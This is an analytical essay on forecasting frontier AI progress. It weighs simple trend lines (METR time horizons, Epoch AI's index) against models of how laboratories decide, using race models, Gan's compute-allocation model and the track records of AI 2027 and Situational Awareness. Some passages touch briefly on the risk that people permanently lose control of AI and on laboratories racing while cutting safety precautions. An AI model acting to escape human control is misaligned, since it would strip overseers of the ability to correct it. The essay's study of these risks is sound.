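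METR's time horizon has also grown exponentially, but METR's estimate of the doubling time has changed a lot. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reported new METR measurements, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The chart these replaced had shown a doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Over one year, a 207-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.4, a four-month one by 8 and an 89-day one by 17.

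The same proportional increase in time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, so a model's time horizon could rise from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, was much harder. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly regularly with task length, so the problem affects the older part of the trend more than the recent part.

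### How well simple forecasts worked for other technologies

Other technologies have records much longer than two years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they forecast later costs by extending the average rate of change over the previous five years. This gave them about 6,400 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, to compare with actual costs.

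In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the effect of the shock is permanent. A forecast made τ years ahead from *m* yearly changes then has a typical error of

K√(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The τ inside the root comes from shocks that arrive after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend in the first place, which a longer record makes less likely.

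Transistor costs fell by about 40% a year, and K was 0.24. With five years of data, the typical error after ten years is 0.24 × √30, or about 1.3 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 3.7. Actual errors across the 53 technologies were larger than the formula predicts because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Allowing for this raises the factor to about 6. But transistor costs fell almost 150-fold in a typical decade, so a forecast wrong by a factor of 6 would still have been much better than assuming no change.

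Forecast errors grow with the time horizon, but they don't jump after four or five years, when Marshall expected forecasts to become unreliable. In forecasts based on five years of data, the typical error is about three times as large at five years as at one year, and five times as large at ten. The firms that made these products also had budget disputes and built the wrong factories, but Farmer and Lafond needed no information about these problems to make their forecasts.

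Some forecasters predict costs from the total number of units that manufacturers have produced, because producers learn from experience. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared this method with a simple trend over time and found that counting units did not improve the forecasts much. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

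Farmer and Lafond's results are still less reassuring for AI than they look. They chose which 13 technologies to drop by looking at the whole record, which a forecaster could not have done beforehand. One of the 13 was nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone forecasting in the 1950s might well have expected it to become cheaper, and would have been wrong for decades. Farmer and Lafond also studied costs, which have a natural unit, whereas a capability index does not. And when K must be estimated from the same data as the trend, their formula for the expected squared error works only with more than three yearly changes, and the current trend in Epoch AI's index has not lasted that long.

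### The arithmetic of cancellation

How much the differences between laboratories cancel out depends on the number of laboratories and how correlated their results are. In the simplest case, the laboratories' best scores on a given date are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. The frontier is the highest of these scores.

With five laboratories, the standard deviation of the highest score is about 0.67σ, compared with 0.45σ for the average of the five scores. Some of the variation between laboratories therefore cancels out in the highest score, but less than in the average.

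Laboratories also have things in common. They buy chips from the same supplier, read the same papers and hire each other's staff. If a share *s* of the variance is common to all of them, the variance of the best score is

σ²(s + (1 − s)v),

where *v* is the variance of the best of several independent results, measured in units of σ². For five laboratories *v* is about 0.45, so when half the variance is shared, the standard deviation is σ√(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45), or 0.85σ.

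| Laboratories | Variation in the best score, independent results | Variation in the best score, half the variance shared | Average lead of the best over a typical laboratory, independent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83σ | 0.92σ | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.75σ | 0.88σ | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 0.67σ | 0.85σ | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 0.59σ | 0.82σ | 1.54σ |

With half the variance shared, the figure can't fall below 0.71σ however many laboratories compete.

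The last column shows the effect of losing one laboratory. If σ is 3 index points and the results are independent, losing one of five equal laboratories lowers the expected record by only 0.4 points, or about ten days of progress. Losing one of two lowers it by 1.7 points, or about six weeks. A three-month pause by every laboratory lowers it by 3.5 points, whether there are two laboratories or ten.

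### How many developers compete at the frontier

Epoch AI's data include the following scores for eight large developers up to mid-August 2026. The last column converts each gap into time, at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best released model | Score | Months behind the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
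| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

The standard deviation of these eight scores is close to 3 points. But the laboratories were clearly not equally likely to lead. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 record models on Epoch AI's line, Google two and Anthropic one. For most of the period, the industry's trend was largely OpenAI's trend. It may have been regular as much because OpenAI progressed steadily as because differences between companies cancelled out.

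The same data give a rough idea of how much the record depended on OpenAI. Without its models, the record would have been 7.5 points lower when o1 came out in December 2024, 3.1 points lower when GPT-5 came out and 5.8 points lower when GPT-5.5 Pro did. These gaps equal three to six months of progress. They assume that other companies would have made the same models without OpenAI. This is doubtful because rivals learned from OpenAI's reasoning models, though they would also have gained some of its researchers and chips. Either way, losing the most successful company would probably have delayed the frontier by months rather than years.

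By the autumn of 2026 the lead was more contested. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI still held the top five places on a rival index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Google's best model scored 50. Google then took the lead with Gemini 4 Carbon and lost it to Claude Fable 5.2 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. So three companies could plausibly produce the best model, and several more were about half a year behind. This much competition makes a trend line fairly safe against small, independent errors at one company.

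Assuming that differences between organisations cancel out is less safe when one company speeds up. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI in research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up (80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*), though Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number from the public version of the study.

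A company's acceleration doesn't affect the industry-wide record until that company takes the lead. If a laboratory gaining 27 points a year starts 5 points behind a leader gaining 14, it catches up in about five months. The industry's trend line keeps the same slope until then and is nearly twice as steep afterwards. Unreleased models make the change even harder to see. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could still be read as one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included.

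### Choices that many laboratories make together

An extrapolated industry trend can be wrong when laboratories change course together, as they did when they turned to reasoning models. Before then, the best models were gaining about 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If that trend had continued, the record in June 2026 would have been about 144, but it was 162.5. The 19-point error equals 16 months of progress at the new rate. Ho and colleagues found a much smaller error when they tested a one-year forecast from September 2024 on an earlier version of the data, so the size of the error depends heavily on which past models are used to fit the trend.

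OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and its rivals followed within months. Competition spread the change through the industry, so it didn't average out. Successful methods usually spread this way because no company wants to be the last without them. Failed methods are more likely to stay with the company that tried them, since its rivals can see that they didn't work. The effects of mistakes should therefore cancel out more than the effects of discoveries.

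Laboratories also share weaknesses. Reinforcement learning works best on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and code, and most benchmarks contain the same sort of problem. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that the tasks its models can complete reliably inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. Averaging over more laboratories wouldn't correct any of this, because they all train their models in much the same way.

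Organisations can also decide to slow down together. OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 were its own, so rivals could easily make up for them. But if the industry-wide slowdown that Amodei called for delayed the frontier by one or two years, the record would end up 14 to 28 points below the line.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have a general reason to distrust trends when policy changes. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised the large statistical models that governments then used to choose their policies. For years, unemployment in many countries had been low when inflation was high, but this relation partly depended on inflation catching people by surprise. If a government deliberately raised inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment would return to its old level despite the higher inflation.

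The AI trends come from years in which companies raced each other, raised as much money as they could and released most models soon after finishing them. A law could change all three. If it required a licence for any training run above a certain number of FLOP, companies would have a reason to stay just below the limit and improve their models in other ways, such as running more experiments or using training data from another model. Models would then be more capable at a given amount of training compute than the past relation between compute and capability predicts. A forecaster who relied on that relation would overestimate how much the law slows progress.

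A rule that required months of testing before release would mainly delay the publication of scores. The old trend line would then overestimate the capabilities of released models, though it would still be roughly right about unreleased ones.

Lucas's argument allows for trend lines to be good forecasts when the rules stay the same, because the relation may then stay the same too. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the evidence in 1995 and found very little that supported his critique in practice, perhaps because most policy changes are small. A law that halted large training runs would be a large change, though, and nobody has data from a period in which such a law applied.

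Organisational models have the same weakness if they rest on past behaviour. A company that has always released its AI systems within two months may stop doing so under a new law, which would make an organisational model that includes this habit wrong too. Lucas's remedy was to start from what people want and what technology allows, and work out how they would respond to the new policy. In practice this usually meant assuming that people choose the best option available to them. That assumption is close to the single-planner assumption that Marshall rejected, so someone who accepts the Lucas critique needn't accept Marshall's solution.

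### What contracts fix, and for how long

Anthropic's contracts run well beyond Marshall's limit of four to five years. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, and further agreements without a fixed price could add $150 to $175 billion. Roughly half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030. Almost all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Reuters had reported an earlier total of $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic would have to pay whether or not it used the chips.

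These commitments set a minimum for Anthropic's compute spending but don't guarantee that the spending will keep growing at its current rate. Half of $900.9 billion, spread evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030, is about $106 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and by You's estimate that rate was growing fourfold annually. At that pace, it would pass $106 billion within about eight months. Further growth would require new contracts, and therefore new decisions by Anthropic, its suppliers and its investors.

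The fourfold trend can't last until 2030, because it would take Anthropic's spending to more than $14 trillion a year, about 12% of last year's world output. A forecaster can see that the trend must slow without knowing Anthropic's internal politics. Predicting when it will slow is harder, and the timing may depend on how long investors stay willing to pay.

How companies use the chips is much less fixed, as OpenAI's pauses and xAI's rental of Colossus 1 showed. A forecaster can therefore project the industry's minimum compute several years ahead, but can project the share of compute that one company uses for training perhaps less than three months ahead.

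The industry's total computing power is more secure than any one company's. If Anthropic couldn't pay for its chips, Google or Meta could rent them, perhaps at a lower price. Frontier progress would probably be delayed by some months while chips and researchers moved to other companies. A general loss of investor confidence would be worse, because it would affect many companies at once and reduce orders for new chips.

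### How large the errors are

An organisational decision matters to a forecast only if its effect is large compared with the forecast's other errors. The table converts several of these quantities into months of progress, at rates of 14 index points a year and one doubling of the time horizon every four months.

| Source of error | Size | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| The whole industry delays by three months | 3.5 points, or a factor of 1.7 in time horizon | 3 |
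| Epoch AI's 90% range for a record model on 3 December 2026 | 165 to 175 points | 8 from end to end |
| A doubling time of 89 or 207 days, after one year | A factor of 5 in time horizon | 9 |
| METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 15 from end to end |
| Missing the turn to reasoning models, by June 2026 | 19 points | 16 |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Lee explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show its limit. A forecaster who can't tell whether a model's limit is 5 hours or 66 would hardly notice a three-month delay in the data. Even a delay at every laboratory would cause a smaller error than the others in the table, and a delay at one laboratory would usually cause a smaller error still.

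Forecasts that start from compute also need a separate estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and recent central estimates range from about 3 times to about 60 times a year. These estimates partly measure different things, and the highest is for how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Even so, if a capability needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and training compute grows fivefold a year, the low estimate puts it about 3.4 years away and the high one about 1.6 years. That 21-month difference is seven times the three-month delay. A trend in index scores needs no separate estimate, because past scores already include the effect of better algorithms.

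Better algorithms also caused most of the error in the best-known forecast of this type. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when companies could afford to train transformative AI. She used biology to estimate how much compute the training would need, for example from the computing a person's brain does as they grow up, or the computing evolution did to produce a human brain. Then she projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to find when companies could buy enough compute. Her central estimate was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to around 2040.

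Retrospectives find that most of Cotra's inputs were roughly right but that she greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, a gain of about 1.3-fold a year. Almost all the available evidence came from image recognition, where Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found a halving every 16 months, and even that rate would have been far too slow. Over five years, a 1.3-fold yearly gain multiplies the value of each FLOP by about 4, while a threefold yearly gain multiplies it by about 240.

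Some critics suspect that social pressure also played a part, because a date in the 2030s would have sounded absurd to many people in 2020. They think Cotra might have adjusted another number if her figure for algorithmic progress had produced such a date. They point out that her 2022 revision contained about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, and that it moved in the same direction as fashionable opinion. However, she had little freedom to choose the algorithmic progress figure, since she had only one study to draw on. The suspicion is also hard to test, and people who guess at forecasters' motives don't have a good record.

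An account of how OpenAI made its decisions would have done little to correct the 2020 forecast, but a few more measurements of algorithmic progress might have corrected it. Connecting algorithmic progress to companies' research spending could also have helped, since research budgets grew enormously after 2020. But a single-planner model can include that connection, as GATE does, without representing disagreement inside a company.

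## How organisations can be built into a forecast, and whether that improves it

A planner is only one way to represent the people who decide how to spend AI research money and use the chips. Every forecasting method needs a decision rule, meaning an assumption about who chooses and what they want. The rule may be only that past choices will keep having the same combined effect.

Several approaches do more than extend a trend line. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE*, has one planner for the whole world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes that nobody slows developers down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a regulator can divide a laboratory's compute. In race models, rival teams make their own choices, and in planning exercises, people play the decision-makers.

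| Approach | Who chooses | What they aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line | Nobody | Past choices keep having the same combined effect |
| *GATE* | One planner for the world economy | The most valuable path of consumption |
| AI Futures Project's model | The leading developer | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Gan's model | A regulator | The lowest risk of catastrophe, within limits on cost and delay |
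| Race models | Each competing team | Its own best expected outcome |
| Exercises | Human players | Whatever they think their role requires |

None of the mathematical models includes bargaining inside a company, although players in an exercise may bargain among themselves.

### The planner in GATE

At every moment, the planner in *GATE* divides the world's output between consumption and four kinds of investment: AI chips, research on better chips, research on better algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. Investing more means consuming less now, but AI systems can then do more of the work later. The planner chooses the path that maximises

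∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt,

where c is consumption per person at time t, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and g is population growth. The last parameter, η, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that under this rule the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. That is fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres, which was to be spread over four years. The figure is so large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and bringing full automation forward even slightly is therefore worth an enormous sum.

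GATE's two optional adjustments, which make the planner undervalue research or doubt how much work AI can automate, leave most of this gap. Because a private company can't capture all the benefits of its discoveries, Potlogea and Ho cut the benefit that the planner sees in research to a tenth, but investment in 2025 barely changed. When they added a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, or some $16 trillion.

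Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main reason for the remaining gap. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, or doubt that robots will soon do physical work cheaply. They may also dislike unknown odds, copy one another, or assume the future will resemble the past. These last explanations are close to Marshall's view that organisations avoid uncertainty. But the model could be wrong about the technology in ways investors have noticed.

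The gap is weak evidence against treating a company as a single planner. A planner for the world counts benefits to everyone, but a planner for OpenAI would count only what OpenAI could earn and borrow, so it would invest far less. GATE also contains no laboratories, so it can't show a company with few rivals holding back a new capability. Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. On that interpretation, GATE is better at estimating what society should spend than at predicting what companies will spend.

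### Progress as fast as technically feasible

The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading company will have an Automated Coder, an AI that the company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In the simplest version, forecasters start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. The time remaining is then

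d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)),

where u is today's uplift, U is the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's central estimates in mid-2026 were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d, which put the Automated Coder about 21 months away. He treats an uplift of 1.04, the lowest figure from a METR study, as roughly the least it could be. Starting from 1.04 would lengthen the wait to 44 months.

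The AI Futures Project accounts for the developer's decisions by making its forecasts conditional on progress going "as fast as is technically feasible", which rules out, for instance, a government slowing it down. The group settled on this condition in 2026, after finding that its documents implied the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none.

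Kokotajlo and his colleagues estimate their forecast's inputs from real companies, which waste some of their compute and sometimes back the wrong project, so "technically feasible" does not mean the fastest pace a perfectly run company could achieve. The forecast extrapolates the pace of companies that were mostly racing, and leaves out any decision to stop.

A condition like this makes the forecast harder to score. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and Meta delayed its Muse agent, so the condition has arguably failed already. If the Automated Coder arrives late, the forecasters could blame the pauses. They can avoid this by stating in advance how long a given pause would delay the Automated Coder. Their latest model helps because it simulates the leading company's training run, and users can reduce the compute available for that run. But someone still has to predict whether a company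 or government will make the reduction.

The group's second method extrapolates the leading company's revenue. The group says this method ignores how the company divides its compute between research and customers. If the company moved chips from customers to research, its revenue would probably grow more slowly and its models would seem further from automating coding, even though its research had sped up.

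Technical judgements have nonetheless moved these forecasts much more than any known pause would. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo (2026) attributes the change mainly to new METR results and a shorter doubling time. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

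### Dividing a laboratory's compute

Gan represents a laboratory's choices more directly. The laboratory divides its compute into a share x for research on capability, a share s for safety research and a share i for serving customers, with

x + s + i = 1.

Capability F runs from 0, when the laboratory has an Automated Coder, to 1, when its AI is better than the best human experts. It grows at the rate

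φ(F)(xK)^ε,

where K is the laboratory's total compute. The function φ(F) shows how productive research is at each level of capability, since better AI makes research faster. The exponent ε shows how strongly research responds to compute. If ε is 1/2, halving the research share multiplies the pace by √(1/2), or about 0.71. A laboratory that gives up half its research compute therefore loses only 29% of its speed.

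The effect on the finishing date is smaller still. In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months, and a laboratory that spends 50% on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers needs 18 months to get from 0 to 1. If it spent only 25% on capability research throughout, it would need about 22 months under the same equation. The delay is four months rather than seven because the laboratory's total compute keeps growing.

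The square root would also reduce the effect of the changes that companies actually make. The estimated rise in Anthropic's research share, from 52% to 66% in a year, would make research only about 13% faster than at the old share. This figure is rough because the estimate includes safety research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. It also depends on ε, and would be 27% if progress were proportional to research compute.

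In Gan's model, a regulator chooses the shares to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, so the model does not predict what a laboratory would choose. In the main comparison, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The time limit represents the risk that a rival overtakes the laboratory. Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan assumed the 75% for the scenario and did not estimate it from evidence.

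A laboratory's managers would face different incentives from the regulator's, because customers pay them this year and safety research may bring in no revenue. A forecaster using Gan's equations would have to replace the regulator with a rule for how managers behave, such as keeping last year's division of compute unless revenue falls short. Developing this rule would require data from several laboratories, few of which disclose how they divide their compute.

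Even the regulator's best choice depends on such data. Gan finds that extra safety compute should come from capability research, not from customers, once capability research takes more than 64% of the total. Gan argues that one laboratory has passed this point, because its accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. But that 73% includes free users and safety research. Without them, capability research's share may well be below 64%, and the recommendation could reverse.

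### Rival teams and human players

In race models, each developer responds to the others. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known one, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In their model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. Disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of safety.

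A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e measures enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each other. If the leader is ahead by Δ and everyone knows it, the leader can afford a safety level of

s = Δ/e,

up to a maximum of 1. If it took any more care, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

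In this model, a narrower lead makes a sensible developer less careful, an effect that is missing from models with one planner for the whole economy. Meta's decision to release Muse after a start-up's agent became popular fits the pattern, if the anonymous accounts are right. But each team in the model is still a single planner that calculates perfectly. It is also unclear what a lead of 0.3 would mean for a real company, so the model is better for working out the direction of an effect than its size or date.

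In planning exercises, people make the decisions. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players lead AI companies and governments. Over several rounds they negotiate with one another and decide which technologies to develop, and facilitators determine the results. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between players often made the situation unstable, and players often reached international agreements that proved fragile. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play senior American officials who must respond to a crisis that advanced AI has caused.

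The players in a game can surprise its designers in ways that an equation can't, because they misread each other, form coalitions and argue within their own teams. However, they don't have a real company's investors, staff or contracts, and the players in RAND's SAFE game designed military forces far more efficient than real ones. A game's designers also decide how fast technology can advance, or what AI can already do when the crisis starts, so a game is little use for forecasting when a capability will exist. It could suggest how officials might react to one. To measure how accurate those suggestions are, researchers would have to record the players' decisions and later compare them with what real officials did in similar circumstances.

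### How two detailed forecasts have done

A few forecasters have published dated predictions about both technology and institutions. The most detailed is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors released in April 2025. It tells a story, often month by month, in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research while the Chinese government tries to catch up.

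Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the early part of the story themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). The quantities they could measure were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change predicted to take a year would take about 18 months. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. It had dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and compute by then, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

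One of the measures furthest behind was how much AI speeds up AI software research as a whole, not only the coding. Part of the shortfall came from the AI Futures Project's estimate for early 2025, which the project says was too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. A better account of how OpenAI makes decisions would not have supplied that missing measurement or corrected the error.

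The predictions about institutions did worse. In the story, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives priority to acquiring chips by mid-2026, but the forecasters found no sign of this. They had expected the leading American company to be secure against criminal hackers and disloyal employees, but judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet secure against current AI agents. Their largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though they suspect the survey question they chose was a poor measure.

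These errors don't affect the headline figure much, because it measures pace. The forecasters can count a benchmark score that arrives six months late as slow progress, but if a government never merges its country's AI companies, there is no pace to measure. A forecaster who hears only that progress is running at about 75% of the speed *AI 2027* predicted could easily conclude that the predicted political events will happen too.

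Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, has a similar record. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which uses evidence up to May 2026, most of his technical and infrastructure predictions had come true or were on course. He expected models to score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, within a generation or two. The best score rose from about 60% at the time to 94% by May 2026. He also predicted that electricity would limit the construction of American data centres more than chips would, and that models would improve by reasoning for much longer.

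Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to bring the leading laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028. So far the laboratories have not merged, Congress has not provided trillions of dollars, and the government has loosened chip export controls, which he expected it to tighten. Several of his deadlines have not passed, so the result could still change. The review also counts some of his recommendations as unfulfilled forecasts, which isn't quite fair, since he could recommend something without expecting it to happen.

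Neither scorecard comes from an independent panel that set its criteria beforehand. *AI 2027* was graded by the people who wrote it, who then used the result as an input to new forecasts. Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. The review of *Situational Awareness* comes from one commentator, who chose which predictions to examine when he already knew the outcomes of many of them.

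Even so, both scorecards suggest that institutions are harder to predict than technology. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both worked at OpenAI, so they knew more than most people about how such a company operates. This knowledge may have helped Aschenbrenner predict reasoning models, since he left only months before OpenAI released its first one. According to the review, however, the idea was not yet the consensus inside the laboratories when he published. Despite their experience there, neither of them foresaw what governments would do.

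The scorecards still can't show whether organisational detail makes a capability forecast more accurate. *AI 2027* describes decisions inside OpenBrain at length, but nobody produced a version without them, and its technical predictions might have been just as accurate without that detail. The worst institutional errors were also about governments, so they are weak evidence of whether a forecaster could predict how a laboratory will divide its compute.

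### Conditional forecasts and forecasts that change behaviour

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues point out that officials often ignore forecasts because a forecast rarely shows how their own decisions would change the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a new law would change that chance to 10% or 30%.

A conditional forecast might estimate next year's best index score twice, once assuming a law limits training runs and once assuming it doesn't. To do this well, the forecaster needs to know how companies would respond to the limit, for instance whether they would move the freed compute into experiments or sell it to customers. Gan's equations show what follows from each response but not how likely each response is.

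These forecasts are hard to check because only one of the two conditions will come true. If the law passes, nobody will observe the score without it. Forecasters can partly solve this problem by making many conditional forecasts and scoring those whose conditions are met. However, governments don't pass laws at random. If they limit training only when progress is alarmingly fast, years with a limit may show faster progress than years without one, even if every limit slows progress.

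Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity and discuss it among the obstacles to checking forecasts. For example, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. The chip industry eventually used this rate to plan its research, and the prediction came true partly because companies and their suppliers feared falling behind it.

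Forecasts of AI could have this effect or the opposite one. If investors believe that an Automated Coder is two years away, they may pay for the chips that make it possible. If the same forecast frightens governments, they may slow development and make the forecast wrong. A trend line can't represent either reaction, but an organisational model could. In Cyert and March's theory, companies adjust their targets to what they see similar companies achieve, and a published forecast could influence those targets too. But the forecaster would then have to predict how widely people will believe the forecast, which is at least as difficult.

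### A fair test

A fair test would compare two forecasts that differ only in whether they use a model of the laboratories. The forecaster would choose a past date, such as 1 January 2025, and use only information available then. Both forecasts would predict the same quantity, for example the highest score on Epoch AI's index 6, 12 and 24 months later. One would extend the trend in that quantity, and the other would adjust the same trend using the model of the laboratories.

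The forecaster would repeat this from many starting dates and compare the average squared errors:

skill = 1 − (error with the organisational model ÷ error with the trend alone).

If the trend line typically misses by 4 points and the organisational model by 3, the skill is 1 − 9/16, or 0.44. A score of zero means the organisational model made no difference to accuracy, and a negative score means it made the forecast worse. A third forecast that treats each company as a single planner would help explain the score. If it were as accurate as the full organisational model, internal bargaining would not be worth including.

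The hardest part of testing such a model on past events is keeping out hindsight. Anyone who models OpenAI today knows that its reasoning models succeeded, and may give the team behind them more influence in the model than an outsider would have in 2024. Using documents from the time helps only a little, because the modeller still chooses which ones matter. Making forecasts now and scoring them later is safer.

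Forecasters have already shown that predictions about AI can be collected and checked. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected predictions about 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses how accurate they were. A future survey could test whether information about organisations improves forecasts by giving a random half of its participants a file on each laboratory's budgets, contracts and past decisions. If those participants predicted more accurately, the file would be the likely reason.

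For each laboratory, the file would need dated figures for:

- total compute, and the shares that go to research, safety and customers
- the share of research compute that goes to final training runs
- the delay between finishing a model and releasing it
- contracts for future chips, and how easily the laboratory can cancel them
- the rules for pausing or releasing a model, and who can change them

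Outsiders have only some of this data. Anthropic's prospectus covers a few periods at one company, and most estimates of final training runs come from analysts, not the laboratories. These gaps would handicap the organisational model, so a poor result might be due more to them than to a fault in Marshall's idea. A laboratory could run a better test internally, but Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they forecast. Whoever scores the results should be independent too.

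The test would also need many forecasts. Suppose the organisational model would come closer than the trend line 60% of the time in the long run. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 190 independent comparisons. Forecasting eight laboratories every three months would provide 32 comparisons a year, so the test would take about six years. In practice it would take longer, because laboratories learn from each other and buy the same chips, so their results aren't independent.

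With so little data, a detailed model can easily fit the past and then fail. Suppose a forecaster fits a model with k adjustable parameters to n past observations, and the random variation around the true trend has variance σ². If the additional parameters contain no real information, the average squared error is about

σ²(1 − k/n) on the old data and σ²(1 + k/n) on new data.

Epoch AI's current trend line has two parameters and is fitted to 13 record models. Its expected squared error is 0.85σ² on those models and 1.15σ² on new ones. Adding six parameters for budgets, routines and internal influence would reduce the error on the original 13 to 0.38σ², so the forecast would seem more than twice as good. But its error on new models would be 1.62σ², about 40% higher than the simple line's. Both forecasts would have larger errors beyond the period of the data.

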